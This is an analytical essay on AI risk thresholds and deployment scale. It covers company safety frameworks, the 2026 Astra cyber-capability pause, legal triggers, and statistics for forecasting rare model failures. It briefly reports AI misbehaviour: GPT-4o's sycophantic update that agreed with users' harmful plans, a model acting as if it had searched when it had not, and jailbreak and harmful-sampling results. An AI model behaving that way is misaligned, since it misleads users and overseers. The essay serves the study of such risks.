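OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose highest level a model reached in 2026, covers a kind of capability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

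These conditions exclude many harms that depend on scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in this version, saying that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria and that many need solutions across society.

OpenAI sets two capability levels for cybersecurity. A model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and have safeguards against misuse before external release and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

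OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Most of the precautions at the High level concern people outside the company, or heavy use inside it, so a High model that stays in the laboratory mainly needs protection from theft. At the Critical level, the precautions apply during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

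Deployment also matters to OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI decides whether they are good enough for a particular deployment and has to reassess them if the conditions change a lot. Its examples of such changes include letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not a tenfold increase in users.

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber safeguards in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described this as a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. Even so, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access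 to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

Acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense when nobody knows exactly where a dangerous step lies. Waiting for proof would have meant running a possibly Critical model under High precautions for another three and a half weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more details. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI said it slowed down because of Astra's test results and the July break-in at Hugging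 Face. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, so the threshold was not the only reason for the pause.

OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a newer test and brought in experts. In the expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cyber functions. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

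The trigger worked here. OpenAI had published this version of the Critical definition in April 2025, sixteen months before Astra came close to it, and slowed down when the model did, despite some disadvantage to itself. The required response was much less settled. The 2025 framework left the Critical standard for safeguards blank, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model got that far. In mid-August 2026 it was still describing the revision as future work. It therefore worked out what a Critical model needs while it had one waiting, which a rule fixed in advance is supposed to prevent.

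A strict reader of the framework could say that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra in the meantime, instead of continuing smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI could reply, also consistently with the framework's wording, that it hadn't determined that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and that it had the safeguards by then.

OpenAI has since put more weight on the conditions in which a model runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. At each stage, the company considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access".

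### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched specific capabilities to specific safety measures, but the company has since rewritten it heavily. Anthropic (2026) introduced a third version in February 2026, citing what it had learned in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It is now organised around a safety roadmap and recurring Risk Reports, some of which go to external reviewers. The AI Safety Levels that used to structure the policy appear in an appendix.

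The Risk Reports come closer to estimating harm in a given setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses internal and external use separately. It claims that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company. A capability score couldn't provide that judgement about deployment.

The August report also covers revised thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 was the fifth version of the policy in less than five months. Frequent revision is reasonable if the company is learning quickly, but a threshold that changes as models approach it loses much of its value as a prior commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening unless companies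 explain their changes. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones, so readers can at least see what has changed.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had stated in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

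This makes it an unusual capability threshold. Like Burtsev's reproduction number, it also depends on how the company uses its models, including how many copies it runs and what work it gives them. Anthropic made its decision before the effect had shown up in its current models, when a warning is most useful but also most likely to be wrong.

It's less clear what Anthropic has to do once a model crosses a threshold. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies share a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose objections thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that the 2026 rewrite gave up Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing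 sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying an earlier Mythos model.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore slow down without a rule that forces it to. Calvin's complaint is about the harder case, in which the company would prefer to carry on.

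Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model deployed without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of the company's framework in September 2025, and Google DeepMind updated the announcement in April 2026. The third version added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own framework. The two companies evidently disagree about whether harm done by changing people's minds should have a capability threshold.

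### Thresholds without a stated tolerance

Critics of these policies often accept capability tests but object to what the policies leave out. In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

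The researchers found that no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

The researchers acknowledge that they measured only whether a company had put a commitment in writing, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, and that the scoring involved judgement. The results are also dated, because Anthropic replaced its top-scoring policy in February 2026.

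OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't give a figure for how much harm OpenAI is prepared to accept. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's refusals, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At Astra's rate, if 100,000 people made one such attempt each, 8,500 would get past this first layer. Other layers, such as filters and account monitoring, would then catch some of them. Whether the result is sufficient depends on how many people try, how many the other layers stop and how much harm OpenAI will accept. Without a figure for acceptable harm, outsiders can't check OpenAI's conclusion even if they accept every test result.

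Developers have decent reasons for using capability as a proxy for risk. Aviation regulators can calculate failure rates from failures and flight hours, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. OpenAI notes in its framework that new kinds of risk may need strong safeguards even though the harm has never occurred. Developers can also test capability before release, whereas a risk estimate at that stage would depend on guesses about who will use the model and what they will try.

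This justifies using capability as the trigger, but a company could still state how much risk it is willing to accept. It could say that it accepts at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a certain disaster, and admit that it can't measure its risk to within a factor of ten. Outsiders could then argue about whether its safeguards plausibly meet that limit. The number might be only for show, and Koessler and colleagues are right to worry about estimates that come out conveniently low, but the company would at least have to defend its number in public.

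A fixed tolerance would also make it visible if companies lowered their standards in response to each other. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, admit the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less when an attacker can use the other model instead. SaferAI's researchers warn that if several companies measure themselves against each other in this way, standards could fall across the industry.

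### What triggers legal duties

Lawmakers have set their own thresholds, some based on reach instead of capability, and the European Union has both kinds. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those with high-impact capabilities. The practical trigger is computation, because the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest this.

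The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users can therefore count towards designating a model that used less computation, but only if the Commission decides to designate it.

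The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules by number of users and has no capability test. These rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The decision was difficult because the Act's categories predate chatbots and ChatGPT is only partly a search engine.

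California's SB 53 combines thresholds for computation, revenue and harm. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its heavier duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must address catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

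| Rule | Trigger | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Capability, through computation |
| EU AI Act, designation | Commission decision on capabilities, test results, users and other criteria | Capability and reach |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | Reach |
| SB 53, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Capability, through computation |
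| SB 53, large developer | A frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue | Capability and company size |

A company can earn $500 million from a handful of customers, so revenue doesn't measure reach. Revenue is probably a better indicator of which companies can afford to comply.

The imaginary System A, with its 100 million users, would exceed the Digital Services Act's threshold if half of them lived in the EU and it counted as a platform. Its $1 million accidents and System B's $100 million losses would both be too small to meet California's definition of catastrophe. The stretched version of System B, with losses of $100 billion, would easily exceed California's damage figure, but its hundred users would leave it far below any threshold based on reach.

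The legal thresholds have also changed what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It applies based partly on the thresholds for training computation in those laws, while the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still uses, applies based on what the model can do.

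SB 53 gives company policies some legal force too. A large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. SaferAI's researchers note that it's still unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since it is very hard to show that a company broke a promise only to "consider" pausing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed going further. On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability.

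OpenAI would define those levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

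## How harm grows with the number of uses

If a company adds users without changing the model, N increases in the formula H = N × a × s × L. Doubling the number of users doubles the expected harm if the other three factors stay the same. This is the simplest version of the claim that danger comes from deployment, and it explains how a model can pass every test and still hurt people once it becomes popular.

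### Failures too rare to appear in tests

If a model does something harmful once in a million uses, someone who tests it 1,000 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day, so a popular chatbot could reach a billion uses quickly.

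The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a model that has passed every test. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model at that limit would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

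The figure of 300,000 is roughly the largest number consistent with the tests, not a forecast, since the real rate could be much lower, or zero. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and they only help if the test prompts resemble what users will type.

### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

Pass-or-fail tests also don't measure how often a prompt produces unwanted behaviour. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one that refuses a dangerous request may comply with the same request the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the share of answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 5% and a prompt with a probability of one in a billion can both pass a single test.

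If people send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues use "aggregate risk" to mean the chance that at least one of many prompts gets a bad answer. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad answer, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

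A large deployment will also include worse prompts than any in the test set. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues take the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls almost linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten points and extend it. With 1,000 test prompts, the points run from about the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000, and the line gives a guess for the worst in 100,000.

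The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save money, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of generating whole answers and judging them.

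The straight-line forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts, had an average error of about 250-fold. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. In a smaller experiment with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the straight line correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

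Jones and colleagues list some serious limits. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, well short of the jump from thousands of tests to billions of uses. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. The Claude 3 and 3.5 models are now old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models.

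Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on eleven newer models, using prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour was mild (starting a reply with an offensive word), but the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They attribute this to a rare kind of prompt that a deployment can contain but the test set lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and nobody can predict the rare ones if the two kinds have little in common. They propose training the model itself so that its worst cases stay close to the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

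Angell and colleagues have tried to measure the individual probabilities better. They deliberately make a model less safe, collect its bad answers, and then correct for how much less likely the original model was to give them. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the forecast by Jones and colleagues could use precise estimates for single prompts as inputs. But Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change a prompt's probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording may be a poor guide to what users will see.

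OpenAI has tested how well it can forecast a model's rate of misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Across 60 forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series, most were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

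That is much better than fiftyfold, though these failures were also more common. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall, mainly because many rates hardly changed. The largest miss for that model was on how often it used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, which in a billion replies is the difference between 17,000 cases and 352,000. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulated and real software around the model.

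The rule of three also applies to the simulation. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes looking for the kinds of prompt where severe behaviour is most common. Developers can now forecast common misbehaviour reasonably well before release, but they still depend on extrapolation or a deliberate search for the rarest and worst failures.

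### Many attempts in place of a better model

More use can also make up for a lack of capability. In the earlier 32-stage task, a system with 90% reliability per stage finished 3.4% of the time. Over 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 97%. Each system from that example needs a different number of attempts to reach a 95% chance:

| Reliability per stage | Success in one attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
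|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72.5% | 3 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 14 |
| 90% | 3.4% | about 90 |
| 80% | 0.08% | about 3,800 |
| 60% | 1 in 12 million | nearly 40 million |

When p is small, the number of attempts needed is about 3/p, which is the rule of three again. An attacker could match the 99% system by running the 90% system about 30 times as often, which might be quite affordable. Matching it with the 60% system would take more than ten million times as many attempts, which probably wouldn't be affordable.

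Angell and colleagues observed something similar in real models. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small and medium-sized open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so 10,000 tries produced nothing harmful for more than 80% of the requests.

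The Olmo result shows why it matters whether attempts are independent. An average success rate of 3.4% could mean that each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success on any target, in which case repeated attempts help. It could also mean that attempts always succeed on 3.4% of targets and never on the rest. In that case, an attacker who tries a randomly chosen target 100 times still has only a 3.4% chance of success. Failed attempts may also alert the defender, who then blocks the next ones. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy when the goal is to open a locked file but much harder when it is to design a molecule.

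The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts with an average 3.4% chance of success give 3.4 successes on average, however closely the attempts are linked. Dependence changes whether those successes come one at a time or in a cluster, which matters a lot when many people rely on the same model.

### People in distress who use ChatGPT

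The largest published figures on exposure concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap between the groups.

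NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1.35 million people expressing suicidal plans or intent. The figure is higher only because NPR applies the same 0.15% to a larger user base of 900 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) confirmed that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates.

These figures measure exposure and don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Distress is common with or without chatbots. In a 2022 US government survey, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A product with 800 million users will therefore reach many people who are already distressed. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two thirds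 of the 0.15%.

OpenAI's updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people therefore wouldn't reliably estimate how many get a bad answer each week.

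The more useful figure is OpenAI's estimate that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses of this kind in real use by 65%. If that held while the number of users grew from 800 million to 900 million and nothing else changed, the weekly number of unsatisfactory responses would still fall to about 39% of its earlier level. These are OpenAI's own measurements, though, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

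It is much harder to learn how often a bad response leads to harm. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg, who died in February 2025, had discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months without telling her family, closest friend or therapist. Without the chatbot, she might have confided in someone who could have intervened, or she might have confided in nobody. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the lack of knowledge on secrecy at the companies, which hold most of the data. A proper estimate would compare similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot, and it would have to count anyone the chatbot helped.

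### A bad update for everyone at once

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it far more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them even when they described harmful plans or false beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that results from its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

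The update mainly changed how GPT-4o tended to behave, for about 500 million weekly users at nearly the same time. Most of them probably got some unearned praise and came to no harm. Suppose one person in 100,000 was in a state where constant agreement was dangerous. A trial with 5,000 people would probably include nobody like that, but 500 million users would include about 5,000 of them.

Nobody has published a count of the people harmed in those few days. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations during 2025. The Digital Trends article notes that these links don't prove the chatbot was the cause, and they aren't specific to the April update.

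OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends, the company says newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The violation rate fell from 14% to about 1%. If that ratio held in real use, the number of users would have to grow about fourteenfold before the newer models produced as many violations as the older one.

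### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are a clearer case because their operators record miles driven and crashes separately. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, studied 7.1 million miles driven without a human behind the wheel. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities.

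At that rate, 7.1 million miles produce about four injury crashes, and 100 million miles would produce 60. The total would rise about fifteenfold without the cars becoming any worse. The effect on public safety depends on what the extra miles replace. Human drivers would have had about 280 injury crashes over 100 million miles, so more deployment means fewer injuries if the taxis take over trips that people would have driven themselves. If the passengers would otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home, the 60 crashes are mostly additional.

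The same question applies to chatbots, but nobody has a comparable human benchmark for a conversation with someone in despair. The expected harm from a system differs from the harm it *adds*, and you can estimate the added harm from the number of uses only if you know what would have happened without the system.

The best-known application of the rule of three is also in car safety. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can learn about them much earlier. Similarly, OpenAI can count a chatbot's unsatisfactory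 answers every day but will rarely learn that someone died.

### Where the straight line bends

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars ran the same software, which incorrectly predicted how the truck would move. Two human drivers would be much less likely to make an identical mistake, because they learned to drive separately.

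Shared faults matter more when society can handle only a limited number of failures at a time. Suppose there are 10,000 copies of the bill-paying assistant, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per day of sending money to the wrong account. The bank can reverse up to 50 such payments a day, and the rest are lost. If the copies fail independently, about ten go wrong each day and the bank reverses practically all of the payments. If they all fail together one day in a thousand, the average is still ten failures a day, but on the day they fail the bank can reverse only 50 payments and the other 9,950 are lost. The average number of payments lost rises from almost none to nearly ten a day, although the failure rate and the number of copies are the same.

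Harm can therefore grow faster than the number of users. If failures are independent, a deployment ten times larger would send about 100 payments a day to the wrong account, twice what the bank can reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the same concern about essential institutions that depend on shared models, because an error could affect them all at once. Switching some copies to a different model would help, but only if the two models don't share training data or other causes of the same mistake.

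Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo fixed its prediction error with a software update for the whole fleet, which nobody can do for human drivers. If a company repaired every fault immediately after its tenth report, a one-in-a-million fault would cause ten failures whether the product had 100 million uses or a billion. Total harm would then grow only as continued use exposed rarer faults.

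Repairs take time, however. Suppose the company needs three days to fix the fault after the tenth report. With a million uses a day, the reports take ten days to arrive, and the fault causes about 13 failures in all. With a billion uses a day, the tenth report arrives within 15 minutes, but another 3,000 failures occur before the repair. Learning from failures keeps harm down only if the company fixes a fault before many more people run into it. People also have to notice the fault, and a user whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may never complain.

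Harm levels off for a different reason when few targets are left. If criminals attack companies at random from a group of 1,000 vulnerable ones, and every attack succeeds, 1,000 attacks reach about 632 companies. The next 1,000 attacks reach only about 233 more, because most hit companies that have already been attacked. Scams are similar because savings that have already been stolen can't be stolen from the victim again.

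The chance of harm per use, s, may also change as a product spreads. Early users of a new tool are often enthusiasts who understand its faults, while later users may include children and people in crisis. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in service than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may reflect changes OpenAI made after release, such as to the standing instructions it gives a model. The variation still supports the deployment side of the argument, because it means a developer can't assume that s stays fixed and simply multiply it by the number of uses.

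### Harms that no single use causes

The formula adds up harmful events, so it gives zero if every use is harmless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that could happen even then. It argues that governments, companies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If AI systems take over most of that work, ordinary people lose much of their influence, even though each replacement may be sensible and every system may do exactly what its owner wants.

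They also think the losses would reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can then press for rules that speed up the replacement of workers. On this account, the danger depends on the share of society's work that AI does. A ministry that gives 1% of its decisions to AI systems can easily take them back, but if it gives away 95% and its experienced staff leave, it might have nobody who could make those decisions.

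Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is implausible if developers can make AI systems that reliably do what their users intend without much extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them and look after their interests. I think this reply works better for people who own capital than for workers, because an AI adviser can warn a worker that he is losing bargaining power without being able to restore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects more generally that delegating work doesn't by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to make the important decisions, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change course.

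A failure rate can't settle this, because the argument doesn't involve any failures. It does show that harm per use can be a poor guide to the effects of very wide deployment. But Kulveit and colleagues assume AI systems that can replace people in nearly all kinds of work. A chatbot that only writes birthday greetings wouldn't disempower anyone even if a billion people used it, so this argument about scale also requires a certain level of capability.

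### When scale matters least

If the chance of success, s, is zero, adding users doesn't raise it, so a bill-paying assistant that knows nothing about biology won't help anyone make a pathogen, however many people use it. When s is very small but above zero, as with the system that needs nearly 40 million attempts, a modest gain in capability may add more danger than any realistic growth in use.

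Scale also matters less when the chance of disaster on each use is high. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each use, cutting its uses from one million a year to 100 lowers the yearly chance of at least one disaster from 63% to 0.01%. If the chance on each use is one in ten, the same cut lowers the yearly chance only from practically 100% to 99.997%. Restricting the second system to 100 uses a year would therefore do almost nothing to prevent a disaster that nobody could recover from.

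## The same model under different access and safeguards

A company can change how much harm a model does without altering the model itself. Besides adding users, it can change who may use the model, which functions they get and what happens when somebody misuses it. If danger comes almost entirely from capability, these changes should have little effect on the harm.

### What a model doesn't know about a request

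Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies the context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that she needs to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker adds it later, so the model never receives it. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also stop people from using it for marketing.

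They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Information on pathogens is already on the internet, they say, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the cells and spreading the result. Most of the questions involved in making such a weapon are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a terrorist. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help with disinformation, and they cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

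Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They first included sexual images of adults who hadn't consented, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a worthwhile tradeoff.

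That last case suggests a more general rule. Let B be the value of an answer to an honest user, and D the expected damage from giving the same answer to a malicious one. Refusing everybody is worthwhile if the malicious share of people who ask is above B / (B + D). With invented figures of B = $1 for a marketing email and D = $10 for a phishing email, the model should refuse only if more than 9% of requests are malicious, which is very unlikely. For a specialised question about a dangerous virus, B might be $100 and D $1 million, so refusing is worthwhile if more than about one in 10,000 people who ask is malicious.

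The argument from context is therefore strong for phishing and much weaker for biology. It also sets a high standard for a safe model, which is that the model can't help at all. A model that refuses to help with the two most dangerous of an attack's ten difficult steps may greatly reduce the chance of success while still answering nearly all of a biologist's questions. Safety is sometimes a property of the model in the sense that training is sometimes the best place to intervene. At other times a filter, an account check or a bank's fraud department will do more, and nobody can tell which without looking at the particular harm.

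Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss deliberate misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also say that studying the model makes sense when the problem is bad legal or medical advice, since a wrong drug dose is wrong for almost everyone who asks.

### Marginal risk

If the model often can't distinguish good uses from bad ones, other defences have to prevent most of the misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would put those defences where the attacker uses the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which stop a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

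They also want assessors to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. Suppose 1,000 criminals attempt a certain attack each year, and 2% succeed with existing tools. A new model raises that to 3%. The criminals who use the model carry out 30 successful attacks, but the model is responsible for only ten of them.

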